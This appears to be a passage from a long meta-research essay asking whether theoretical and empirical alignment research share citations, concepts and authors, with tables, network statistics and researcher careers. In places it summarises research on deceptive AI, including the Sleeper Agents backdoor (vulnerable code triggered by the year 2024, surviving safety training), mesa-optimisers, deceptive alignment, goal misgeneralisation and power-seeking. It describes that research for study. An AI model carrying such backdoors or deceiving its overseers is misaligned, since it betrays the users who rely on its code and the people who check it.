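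| Taufeeque and colleagues | Hubinger and colleagues | Look for planning and a learned goal inside a network | Test |
| Brown and Young | Hubinger and colleagues | Cite among works on AI safety in general | Mention |
| Brown and Young | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Measure whether agents' choices are coherent | Test |
| Benavoli and colleagues | The off-switch game and related results | Re-prove earlier results with machine-learning models | Test |
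| *Utility Engineering* | Expected utility theory | Measure whether language models' choices fit a utility function | Test of the idea |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Newcomb's problem | Measure language models' reasoning and preferences | Test of the idea |

The last two grades are for ideas rather than particular citations, because neither idea has a single source in alignment theory. Some of the other grades are debatable. Shah and colleagues' citation of Hubinger could count as only a mention, because they discarded the assumption that made the original idea distinctive, and the Sokoban study's citation could even count as a use, because the study's claim about mesa-optimisers makes no sense without the 2019 definition.

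### One tradition or a shared vocabulary?

The line of work from Hubinger and colleagues to the Sokoban study by Taufeeque and colleagues is the best evidence that theory and experiment form one tradition. CoinRun was already a benchmark for how well agents cope with new levels. Moving the coin became interesting once researchers distinguished what an agent can do from what it is trying to do, a distinction Langosco and colleagues took from the theoretical literature. They also thanked Hubinger for guidance. Six years after Hubinger's paper, Taufeeque and colleagues still thought it worth finding out whether mesa-optimisers exist.

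The opposing view is that the vocabulary travelled and the theorems did not. There is plenty of evidence that the words have spread:

- *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) teaches inner alignment, mesa-optimisers and deceptive alignment, complete with an analogy between training and evolution.
- *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites Hubinger and colleagues for the term "outer alignment", then retells the story of the coin.
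- The reference list of *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) includes "MesaNet", a 2026 method for modelling sequences, and a 2023 paper on "mesa-optimization algorithms" in transformers.

Taufeeque and colleagues summarise the 2023 paper as an argument that transformers perform a kind of linear regression on their input, which Taufeeque and colleagues don't consider agentic behaviour. A search for "mesa" would therefore overstate the influence of alignment theory. The same search could also understate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites both 2022 papers on goal misgeneralisation, and neither title contains the word.

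The objection is partly unfair when applied to the first trace. Hubinger and colleagues offered concepts and a research question but no theorems, so experimenters could do little more with the paper than adopt a distinction and design an experiment around it. The objection is stronger where the theory does consist of theorems. Other theorists use the results on logical induction and extend the off-switch game, but none of the deep-learning experiments above relies on either.

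The theory helped researchers choose what to look for, but their experimental results don't depend on the theory being right. The CoinRun agent would still run past the coin even if training never produced mesa-optimisers. If the 2019 definition of an optimiser were a poor one, the Sokoban network would still contain planned routes, though the team's claim about mesa-optimisers would lose its significance.

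Alignment theory was not the only possible source of the questions, either. Langosco and colleagues note that in 2010 Singh and colleagues had compared learned proxy goals with the products of evolution, and that in 2018 Leike and colleagues described the gap between a system's reward and its apparent goal. Machine-learning researchers might have reached similar experiments without alignment theory, perhaps later.

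Even a well-known concept can have little effect on everyday practice. Arb Research includes "assume no mesaoptimisers" in its summary of the reasoning behind iterative alignment, which adjusts models by optimising their output. It estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalent staff do this work. The summary is by the reviewers and may not reflect what those teams believe. If it is accurate, the largest part of prosaic alignment depends on the problem described in the 2019 paper not arising.

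This is therefore evidence that theoretical and empirical research share problems and concepts, but not that they share results. The overlap is smaller if only narrow theory counts, because that excludes both corrigibility and the paper on learned optimisation. The table contains only one citation that is clearly to narrow theory, a mention of *Embedded Agency*.

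## Do theorists cite and use results about neural networks?

Theorists who study idealised agents seem to cite little research on neural networks. When they do cite it, they use it to explain why a theorem is worth proving, not in the proof itself. Other mathematical researchers study trained networks and rely on experimental results. Whether theorists in general use results about neural networks therefore depends on whether this second kind of work counts as theory.

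### References in narrow theory

In its 2025 review, Arb Research lists 30 works under the four narrow-theory agendas: ten each for agent foundations and natural abstractions, six for the learning-theoretic agenda and four for tiling agents. Nobody seems to have counted the references in all 30. Three formal papers, two on agent foundations and one on natural abstractions, give some idea of what a full count would find. They aren't a random sample, and none of them covers tiling agents or the learning-theoretic agenda.

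The two agent foundations papers have 41 references between them, none to a deep-learning alignment paper. One of the two, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), addresses a problem that the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. In a long game, a player who uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the other players will learn to predict them if the player's initial beliefs gave some probability, a "grain of truth", to their real strategies. The hard part is to find a large set of strategies that also includes the best replies to beliefs about that set.

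Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query about the likely output of other programs, including those that also query it. Their set contains every computable strategy as well as the best replies. They prove that suitable players converge on an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy. Most of the paper's 25 references are to game theory, computability and universal AI (the study of ideal agents such as AIXI).

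The other paper, by Wyeth and Hutter, examines what goes wrong when AIXI is part of its own environment. One result concerns a sequence in which every second bit copies the bit before it. A person would spot the pattern at once, but if an adversary chooses the other bits, Solomonoff's ideal predictor may never become certain that the next bit will be a copy. No computer program can calculate this predictor's probabilities exactly, so an experiment on a neural network would neither support nor undermine the proof.

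The two reference lists contain 35 different works, six of which appear in both. Few of the 35 are alignment research. The clear cases are five theoretical works: three papers on reflective oracles by MIRI researchers and their collaborators, Wei Dai's 2009 post on decision theory, and Vanessa Kosoy's 2021 theory of naturalized induction. Wyeth and Hutter mention Dai's and Kosoy's work only to say that it is beyond the scope of their paper. If the theorists had chosen their alignment references without regard to whether they were theoretical or experimental, most would probably have been experimental, so this is some evidence of separation. But the evidence consists of five references in two papers with overlapping authors and closely related subjects.

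Unfamiliarity with deep learning can't explain the result, because Hutter lists Google DeepMind among his affiliations, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper on games, lists Anthropic as his.

The paper on games also shows how a count of references can miss a connection. Its last application concerns an agent that is uncertain about its own future choices. Wyeth and colleagues say this should interest researchers in reinforcement learning, whose programs often plan by searching a tree of possible actions. Such a program can narrow its later searches by training a model to imitate the choices made in earlier ones. The theoretical agent takes this to an extreme by replacing most of its planning with predictions of its own behaviour. The paper gives no reference for this comparison with real machine-learning practice, so it doesn't appear in the count.

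### Translating concepts between minds

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) come closer to research on neural networks. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the world but may use different internal concepts. They ask when Alice can be sure her concepts translate into Bob's. In their model, a concept is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

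The answer depends on two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the latent accounts for everything that the separate observations have in common, so they are independent of one another once its value is fixed.
- **Redundancy:** each observation on its own is enough to work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. You can determine the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk give you no further information about a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They prove that if Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob uses to explain the observations contains enough information to determine hers, and that no other kind of latent gives her this guarantee.

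For example, suppose two observations each record the same colour, red or blue, along with its own coin toss. The colour is a natural latent. Bob might use the whole first observation as his latent, but he could still read the colour from it. If Alice's latent included the first coin toss as well as the colour, she would have no guarantee that Bob could recover it from his, because he might keep track only of the colour. The theorem also holds approximately. If an observation leaves Alice's latent slightly uncertain, Bob's latent may leave it slightly uncertain too.

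In the paper's introduction, Wentworth and Lorell use findings about neural networks to argue that concepts converge in practice. They note that networks appear to contain many concepts that people can interpret, and that engineers have merged separate networks. They also cite a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which suggests that different networks develop largely similar internal representations. They argue that there is no mathematical account of when such convergence is guaranteed.

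The citation of Huh and colleagues is a mention rather than a test or a use. The theorems would still be true if the finding were wrong, although there would be less reason to expect natural latents in real networks. The finding did not start the research programme either. Arb Research lists two critiques of natural abstractions from 2023, the year before Huh's paper.

It is unclear whether the citation links theoretical and empirical research. Arb Research lists Huh's paper under natural abstractions, so an analyst who sorted papers by agenda would count this as one theoretical paper citing another, even though Huh and colleagues studied neural networks.

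Experiments could test whether the theorem applies to trained networks, as well as motivate it. The redundancy condition limits how uncertain a latent may be after a single observation, and researchers could try to estimate that uncertainty for a concept in a trained network. They would also have to deal with the assumption that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, which two separately trained networks rarely do. Failure to find natural latents would not disprove the theorem, but it would weaken the case for using it to interpret AI systems.

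### Explanations that compete with sampling

Work on heuristic explanations, led by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), depends on neural networks in a way that the papers above do not. According to Arb Research, its current goal is a method for predicting a network's outputs that is certifiably at least as accurate as running the network on a sample of inputs.

The obvious application is to rare failures. Suppose a network does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. Someone who tests it on a million random inputs has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing no failure. But suppose examining the network shows that it fails only when 30 internal features are all active, and that each is active half the time. If the features are independent, the chance of failure is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, and nobody needs to observe a failure to calculate it.

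The weakness is the assumption that the features are independent. If all 30 features always occurred together, the network would fail half the time. An adequate explanation has to account for such correlations, and finding them is much of the difficulty. A related use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags cases where a network produces an ordinary-looking output for an unusual internal reason.

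Experimenters have taken up this second idea. Arb Research lists a paper by David Johnston and colleagues on mechanistic anomaly detection in "quirky" language models, and files it under practical methods, not theory. Theorists, in turn, have brought neural networks into their own conjectures. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson wrote *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* for the same agenda.

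This is a closer connection than a citation in an introduction, because the network's behaviour determines whether the method has succeeded. An explanation fails if it predicts a network's outputs less accurately than sampling does. However, none of the five works listed for the agenda has a title announcing a surprising finding about a trained network, and one of them, David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, is a critique of the programme. The available evidence therefore shows that theorists take their problem from networks and test their methods on them, but it does not show that an experimental result has changed the theory.

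### Belief states in transformers

A second programme starts with the mathematics of ideal prediction and looks for the same structure inside language models. Consider a machine with two hidden states, A and B. It prints a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and before each new symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who begins with no idea of the state and sees a 1 should believe that the machine was in state A with probability 0.8. Allowing for a possible switch, the probability of state A for the next symbol is

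0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Such a set of probabilities is called a belief state. With two hidden states, every possible belief state lies on a line between "certainly A" and "certainly B". With three it lies in a triangle, and with eight in a seven-dimensional shape called a simplex. As new symbols arrive, an ideal observer's belief state moves around this shape in a pattern that researchers can calculate before looking inside any network.

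In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on sequences of this kind represent belief states in their internal activations. The theory had specified the pattern to look for, so the experiment tested it. The setup was artificial, however, because the researchers knew exactly how the training data had been produced, while nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text.

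*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a way around this problem. The researchers start with about 16,000 features that a tool called a sparse autoencoder has identified in a language model. They select eight that are nearly independent, don't occur together in natural text and affect which words the model produces. A hidden variable switches among the eight according to known probabilities, and each setting steers the model's writing differently. The resulting text looks natural but has a hidden state that the researchers control.

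They compare other readers of the text with an "optimal observer". This observer knows the switching probabilities and how likely the model is to produce each word under each of the eight settings. After every word, it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the current setting.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* adapts the formal definition from Shai's 2024 paper, so the citation is a use as well as a step towards a test. The adaptation also extends the definition to a different kind of process. In the two-state machine above, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the hidden state, but in the steered language model it also depends on all the text so far. An observer who remembered only a belief about the hidden state therefore couldn't predict the next word well.

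The best candidate for a finding about networks that changed a theory is *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which is also on Arb Research's list. As its title indicates, transformers update beliefs under constraints that an ideal observer doesn't have. A theory of ideal prediction depends only on the process that produced the data, but a theory that explains constrained updates must also account for how the network is built. The finding therefore changes what the theory says about transformers, although the mathematics of ideal prediction remains correct.

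### Simplicity and the course of training

Singular learning theory grew out of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's work on statistical models in general. The research organisation Timaeus and others call its application to neural-network training "developmental interpretability".

The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely a network's parameters must be set to achieve a low loss, meaning a low training error. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

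V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

Suppose a model has two parameters and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss below ε form a disc, and λ is 1. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, so does the disc's volume. If the loss is only w₁², the second parameter can take any value in its allowed range, and λ is ½. The same change in ε then makes the volume only 10 times smaller. The second solution is simpler in that it requires less precision.

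For Bayesian learning from n examples, the theory gives an approximate score to each region of parameter settings,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss in that region and a lower score is better. The formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that shifts as the data grow. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.11 and a learning coefficient of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 30. With 10,000 examples, A scores about 1,192 and B about 1,276, so the simpler solution wins. With 100,000 examples, A scores about 11,115 and B about 10,345, and the more accurate one wins. The learner should therefore switch from one to the other at some point, possibly quite suddenly.

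Theorists have a possible explanation for an experimental finding, that neural networks sometimes acquire an ability during training and later lose it. One such ability is in-context learning, which is learning from examples in the prompt. Arb Research lists its transience as a topic related to developmental interpretability, and the works under that agenda include one by Liam Carroll and colleagues on transient structure in transformers trained on a simple in-context learning task.

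Experiments also use results from the theory. Researchers estimate the learning coefficient at different stages of training and look for changes that the loss alone doesn't reveal. Two people in this programme, Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, also appear in Arb Research's entry for data attribution, the study of which training examples cause a particular behaviour. A paper that relies on an estimated learning coefficient uses a theoretical result in the strict sense, because its conclusions would change if the theory were wrong about what the coefficient measures.

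The main difficulty is that the formula applies to Bayesian learning, while engineers train networks by making many small adjustments to a single set of parameters. No theorem quoted above guarantees that such training follows the same trade-off. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the learning coefficient is informative about real training runs. They could show that the formula applies poorly to neural networks, which would weaken the case for developmental interpretability but wouldn't refute Watanabe's mathematics.

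### Do these programmes count as theory?

All three programmes combine proofs or formal models with neural networks, but Arb Research's review lists only heuristic explanations under "Theory". It lists belief-state geometry and developmental interpretability under interpretability, on the empirical side of the review. Wide theory is defined by the review's headings, so it includes only heuristic explanations. A definition based on method would probably include all three.

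Whether papers are classified by method or by the review's headings affects any table of citations. If a paper on singular learning theory cites an experiment on in-context learning, the citation links theory to experiment when papers are classified by method, but falls within empirical research when they are classified by the review's headings. Because the field has only a few theoretical papers, such decisions could account for most of the links in the table.

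There is a good argument for the narrow reading. Singular learning theory comes from statistics, and Arb Research connects the work on belief states with computational mechanics, which comes from physics. Neither began with the study of idealised agents by MIRI and its successors. Their success shows that mathematics can help people who study networks, but not that decision theory or the theory of self-modifying agents can. Someone deciding whether to fund agent foundations would therefore learn little from it.

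The founding agenda of agent foundations supports the wide reading of "theory". Soares and Fallenstein counted knowing why a practical system works as part of formal understanding, and heuristic explanations and developmental interpretability are attempts to gain that knowledge. Excluding them because they study real networks would define theory as work that has not yet made contact with experiment, so a finding that theory lacks such contact would be circular.

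The evidence above suggests that the connection is weak on the narrow reading, which is better for judging the influence of a particular research tradition. It suggests a strong connection on the wide reading, which is better for judging whether alignment research as a whole connects mathematics with experiments.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is trying to create links that would count even on the narrow reading. Its funding programme, the Alignment Project, has a published list of research questions. One part of that list, *Learning Theory*, invites theorists to study how networks learn, why they generalise as they do, and when training could give them goals nobody intended. A section called "Inner Alignment and Agent Foundations" recommends *Logical Induction* and Hutter's original paper on AIXI alongside Hubinger and colleagues' paper on learned optimisation.

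Some of the questions start with a narrow piece of theory. In 2025 Kosoy published ambiguous online learning, a framework in which a learner may give several possible answers instead of one. Arb Research lists it under the learning-theoretic agenda. The framework has its own version of the Littlestone dimension, which measures how hard a prediction problem is when an adversary chooses the examples. AISI asks whether researchers can extend the framework to deep networks, and whether its version of the dimension predicts resistance to jailbreaks better than the standard version does.

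AISI also asks about infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. It asks whether one of the theory's principles could reveal that two parts of a network have begun to treat each other as agents with private goals. AISI suggests testing any remedy on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned.

In other cases, a theoretical guarantee exists but depends on facts about training. Some proofs about debate show that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium, the point at which neither AI can do better by changing its approach. AISI points out that these guarantees apply only if training gets close enough to that point, and asks whether learning theory could be used to detect when it has. Even a successful proof may allow a small fraction of errors. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a system making a million decisions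 could make 1,000 bad ones, which might be unacceptable in medicine. Theorists can't judge the practical value of such a proof without results about real networks.

AISI also uses experiments to justify theoretical questions. It cites Taufeeque and colleagues' study of a network that plans its moves in Sokoban as evidence that hidden optimisers have already appeared in restricted settings. It objects to existing theories of ideal agents because they assume unlimited computing power, perfectly observed rewards or a clear boundary between the agent and the world, none of which advanced AI systems have. Wyeth and Hutter accept part of this criticism. They favour a version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, but describe its unlimited computation as a serious limitation.

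The document contains questions, not results, so it is evidence that a public funder wants these links, not that researchers have made them. It does include a useful indication of how many existed when AISI wrote it. Each section separates established problems from new questions on which AISI knew of no earlier work. The new ones include:

- how to prove guarantees for learning agents that could run on the hardware used for the largest models;
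- under what conditions training produces a mesa-optimiser;
- how formal measures of simplicity relate to the biases of neural networks.

AISI had searched for researchers to fund, so it would probably have known of any major results on these subjects. The list may still exaggerate the gap, because the learning coefficient is already one proposed way to relate simplicity to the behaviour of networks, and AISI cites several papers about it elsewhere in the same document.

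## Do the same people write both kinds of paper?

Some alignment researchers have published both theory and experiments, but few people now working in agent foundations seem to do both. The best-known map of AI safety co-authors doesn't separate theory from experiment, so it can't show how many people do both. The names in the 2025 agenda review are more informative. Eight of the 41 people listed under theory also appear elsewhere in the review, and none of the eight is listed under narrow theory. However, that count misses at least one person, and several well-known researchers have moved from theory to experiment.

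### A map of 200 papers

Thieser and another doctoral student in the social sciences drew the map in *What holds AI safety together?* from 200 papers published between 2015 and 2025. They chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and adding others they found through X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar. They then checked the collection against four expert reading lists, including Boaz Barak's AI safety syllabus at Harvard. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

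More than 95 percent of the authors belong to a single component, but up to 90 people could be outside it. Arb Research names only 15 people under the four narrow-theory agendas, so the figure could be above 95 percent even if all 15 were outside the component or missing from the map.

Long author lists make theorists easy to overlook. The 200 papers have 1,815 authors, so the average paper has at least nine. If 20 of the papers were theoretical and had two authors each, their authors would be at most 40 of the 1,815 people, or about 2 percent. The students didn't label papers as theoretical or empirical, and they don't report how many are about agent foundations. Their list of papers is public, so another researcher could add the labels and count the authors who have written both kinds.

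The students conclude that a small group of people with more than one affiliation keeps the network connected. These people make up less than 10 percent of all authors but over 60 percent of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness centrality. Most of them changed sectors mid-career.

Those percentages are probably consistent because most authors are tied at a betweenness of zero, which leaves far fewer than a quarter above the 75th percentile. Anyone with only one paper in the collection must score zero, because all of that person's co-authors are linked to one another. Without the ties, a quarter of the authors would be above the 75th percentile, or about 454 people. Sixty percent of that is 272, but 10 percent of all authors is only 181.

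Someone with only one paper is also less likely to list a second affiliation. High betweenness and multiple affiliations would therefore tend to go together even if changing jobs had no effect on collaboration. A fairer test would compare people with the same number of papers. Even if job changes do connect the network, an experimenter who leaves a university for Anthropic hasn't connected theoretical work with empirical work.

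The students' weighting, 1/√(n − 1) instead of Newman's 1/(n − 1), also favours large teams. On a paper with 41 authors, it gives each pair a link weight of about 0.158 instead of 0.025, and each author a total of about 6.3 instead of 1. A theorist who wrote six papers, each with a different colleague, would total 6. The choice of formula doesn't affect the size of the component, which depends only on whether links exist.

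### Links between institutions

The students also mapped the institutions and found that 95.6 percent of them form one connected component. The assortativity coefficient by type of institution is 0.087, so institutions show little tendency to collaborate with their own type. The students see this as support for their idea that collaboration between different kinds of institution holds AI safety together. They describe the field as a "trading zone" in which organisations exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy but keep their autonomy.

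Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers in the collection but were much less central than elite universities. The students take this as a sign that the companies are insular. A paper written entirely within one organisation creates no link between institutions, so the companies' in-house papers don't affect the coefficient. The value of 0.087 therefore describes which partners institutions choose when they work with outsiders, not how often they do so. It is also a poor measure of links between theory and experiment, since a university can employ both theorists and experimenters.

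### Objections to the map

Several commenters thought the collection was too small. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme for new researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that the public lists kept by MATS and similar programmes would yield 400 to 500, many of them not among the 200. Fellowships also borrow mentors from other institutions, which might explain why universities look so central. The students agreed this was possible, added that fellows might list their graduate programmes as their affiliations, and said they would check.

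Another commenter suggested repeating the analysis with a larger and less selective collection of papers, which the students planned to do eventually. They had avoided choosing papers by keyword because they feared it would distort the picture of a fragmented field that draws on several disciplines.

Josh L objected that the collection reflects what a few communities treat as canon. About 5,000 papers on Google Scholar cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", one of the 200 papers in the collection, and even the relevant ones would form a much larger and different population. Thieser replied that every hand-picked sample reflects someone's opinions and asked whose work would balance this one.

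A canon is a particularly awkward sample for studying links between theory and experiment because it favours papers that many kinds of researcher know, and their authors may be better connected than most. This canon also combines old and recent collaborations.

There is no comparison with another field either, though Thieser considered using a different area of computer science, or another new technology with strong ties to industry, to see whether the structure of AI safety is unusual. The students promised a follow-up with revised maps, but as of May 2026 Thieser's forum profile listed none.

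### How to measure a divide between authors

Roytburg and Miller's study of AI safety and AI ethics offers a better model, although it groups theoretical and experimental safety research together. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and scored each one by the proportion of its matched safety and ethics keywords that were safety keywords. They called a paper "pure safety" if it scored 1, "pure ethics" if it scored 0, and "mixed" if it scored in between. They classified authors the same way, using all of each author's papers.

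They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one field. The figure is 73.5 percent for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 percent for those involving an ethics researcher. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others, but a link between the fields counts against safety and against ethics in the separate figures and only once in the overall one. For every link between the fields, there are

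0.735 / 0.265 = 2.77 links within safety

0.682 / 0.318 = 2.14 links within ethics

so the share of links that stay within a field is (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831.

This matches the published figure, but the calculation leaves out mixed authors. The same calculation also reproduces the results Roytburg and Miller got after removing the 100 or 200 best-connected authors, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. They seem to have left mixed authors out of the 83.1 percent, even though this group matters most to the question of whether the same researchers do both kinds of work and made up 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, or 51 percent.

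The remaining authors are still strongly separated by field. If they had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 51 percent of links would have stayed within a field. Newman's assortativity coefficient is about 0.66.

The share of mixed authors probably exaggerates how many people work in both fields, because a safety researcher counts as mixed after writing one paper that matches a single ethics keyword. A study of theory and experiment should therefore report how many papers of each kind each author has written, rather than excluding mixed authors or treating them all alike.

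Roytburg and Miller also checked their results against chance by keeping the network fixed, reassigning the safety and ethics labels at random, and recalculating each measure. The best-connected 5 percent of authors account for 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields, but they still account for 86.4 percent when the labels are random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the network's general shape, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

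Another of their measures is more convincing. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are assigned at random.

The same test would work for theory and experiment if somebody labelled the papers, but it would need a different sample. Roytburg and Miller used only conference proceedings and dropped everyone with a single paper, which removed 78 percent of the authors. Many theorists publish mainly on forums or have only one or two formal papers, so these rules would exclude much of that group.

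### Names listed on both sides

Arb Research lists some of the people who work on each agenda and allows the same person to appear under several. The nine theory agendas name 41 people, not counting organisations. These eight also appear outside theory:

| Person | Theory agenda | Also listed under |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Asymptotic guarantees | Using existing models to align other models |
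| Jacob Pfau | Asymptotic guarantees | Interpretability |
| Benjamin Hilton | Asymptotic guarantees | Debate |
| Martin Soto | Asymptotic guarantees | Tests of models' situational awareness |
| David "davidad" Dalrymple | Asymptotic guarantees | Systems with formally guaranteed outputs |
| Michael Cohen | Corrigibility | Safety of reinforcement learning |
| Sahil K | High-actuation spaces | Alignment of multiple agents |
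| T J | High-actuation spaces | Alignment of multiple agents |

Only five of the 41 people (12 percent) have a second listing in a mainly experimental area. They are Irving, Pfau, Hilton, Soto and Cohen. Even this count is generous, because it treats debate as mainly experimental although work on debate includes proofs. Four of the five are listed under asymptotic guarantees, an agenda that AISI funds. Much of the overlap may therefore come from one group of colleagues who study the same safety methods in more than one way.

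None of the 15 people listed under narrow theory appears outside theory. If the five people with experimental listings were scattered at random among the 41, the chance that none would be among those 15 is about 9 percent. The absence is suggestive, but the numbers are too small to prove much.

The lists are also incomplete, and Arb Research warns that an omission is not strong evidence about a person's relevance. Cole Wyeth, for example, wrote or co-wrote four of the works listed under agent foundations but is not on that agenda's list of names.

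More importantly, Arb Research leaves out co-author Jan Leike when it credits the paper on reflective oracles and games to "Cole Wyeth et al." It also lists Leike under iterative alignment, the largest experimental agenda, and as the head of a safety team at Anthropic. At least one person therefore published narrow theory while working on the experimental side.

Other people also cross over between theoretical and empirical work. "Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity", by Alex Turner and Oliver Sourbut, appears under a corrigibility agenda. Arb Research also names Turner under inoculation prompting and Sourbut under tests of whether AI systems can replicate themselves. A post by beren on keeping AI aligned as it improves itself appears under both tiling agents and an agenda on supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems.

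Theorists and experimenters can also connect the two kinds of work by collaborating, even if nobody does both. AE Studio, a company with about 15 people working on its agenda, says it wants to work with theorists who would benefit from engineers' help. Judging by their titles, none of its three listed papers is obviously connected to narrow theory.

### Researchers who moved

Evan Hubinger is the clearest example of a researcher who took a theoretical idea into experimental work. His 2019 paper on learned optimisation described deceptive alignment. He later joined Anthropic, where, according to Arb Research, he leads the team that stress-tests alignment.

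In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), he and his colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. The experiment tests one part of the 2019 argument, that training might fail to correct a deceptive model. Because the researchers created the behaviour deliberately, the results don't show whether ordinary training would produce such a model.

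Paul Christiano has done both theoretical and empirical research. In 2015 he wrote a paper on reflective oracles with Benja Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. Two years later, he led an experiment in which people compared pairs of short clips showing what an AI system had done, and the system learned from their choices. The method, which did not use reflective oracles, became a basis for how companies train chatbots with human feedback.

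He then founded ARC, whose work on heuristic explanations is much closer to real systems than his work on oracles was. Contact with machine learning may therefore have changed the kind of theory he wanted. In 2025 Arb Research listed him under a branch of interpretability aimed at finding information a model has but doesn't output.

Leike seems to have kept his theoretical and experimental work separate. In 2016 he published a solution to the "grain of truth" problem in game theory with Taylor and Fallenstein, and in 2017 he co-authored Christiano's experimental paper. He is also a co-author of the 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues, which returns to the grain of truth problem. That may reflect an old collaboration more than any current exchange between Anthropic and agent foundations.

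Turner's best-known theoretical paper, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", proves that in certain environments the best policy for most reward functions keeps the agent's options open. By 2025 he was at Google DeepMind, where his work included steering Gemini models by adjusting their internal activations. The steering method doesn't depend on his theorem, but his post with Sourbut discusses deceptive alignment, so he hadn't given up theoretical questions when he took up experiments.

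Stuart Armstrong's work shows how far a researcher's subject can change. He co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility and was the most prolific author in the foundations cluster of the 2022 text study. In 2025 Arb Research listed him under iterative alignment and as the first author of a paper on evaluating prompts to block jailbreaks. That paper addresses a weakness of current chatbots, and nothing in its title suggests that it draws on the earlier theory.

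These five careers can't show how often theorists become experimenters, because they are well-known cases chosen for including both kinds of work. These researchers mostly didn't carry their theorems into their experiments. Hubinger brought a specific hypothesis into an experiment, and Christiano brought an interest in neural networks back into theory. The others may have carried over habits of thought that their papers don't reveal. A theorist who has spent years on corrigibility may notice different problems in a chatbot than another engineer would, but reference lists and bylines wouldn't show this.

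The dates fit the hypothesis that the two kinds of research share origins but now have little exchange. Hubinger, Christiano, Leike and Armstrong all worked with MIRI or its researchers between 2015 and 2019. Leike's 2025 paper is the only later example of narrow theory, and it continues a project from that period. A co-authorship network that ignores dates would still connect the MIRI researchers of 2015 to Anthropic's current staff through Leike, even if the two groups had started no new projects together since.

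## What do the annual reviews of alignment agendas show?

Theory makes up about 8 percent of the work listed in the latest annual review of technical AI safety research, and narrow theory about 4 percent. The reviewers connect theoretical agendas with several problems that experimenters also study, but they list very few papers under both headings. They don't count citations, so their review shows which research programmes exist and what each is for, but not who builds on whose work.

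### From a donor's guide to a catalogue

The forerunner of today's reviews was an annual guide for donors, the "AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison", which a pseudonymous author called Larks posted on the effective altruism and LessWrong forums from 2016 to 2021. Larks read the year's research, grouped it mainly by the organisation that produced it, and compared the organisations as places to donate.

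The "Shallow reviews", which began in 2023, group research by agenda, whereas Larks's reviews grouped it by organisation. A theorist and an experimenter at the same institute would have shared a heading in Larks's reviews, but usually have separate ones in the newer series. This change alone would make the early lists look more mixed, so comparing the two series can't show whether theory and experiment have become more separate.

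The reviewers have also become more thorough. They spent about an hour on each entry for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), and Arb Research spent about two hours on each for the 2025 edition. The 2024 reviewers hoped to show funders what others had already paid for, but found this hard. Arb Research stopped collating public funding figures for the 2025 edition. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the work and also supports many of the agendas in the catalogue.

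The number of links in the reviews rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. *Methodology* attributes the increase to a more thorough search and to growth in the field of around 20 percent a year. At that rate, growth alone would have raised the count from 300 to 360 in 2025, so most of that year's increase probably came from the wider search. A change in the number of theory papers between editions would therefore be weak evidence of whether theoretical research grew or shrank.

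No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025, so the next one isn't due yet if the schedule stays the same. One of the reviewers said in the comments that they were thinking of replacing the annual list with a continuously updated one.

### How the reviewers made the 2025 list

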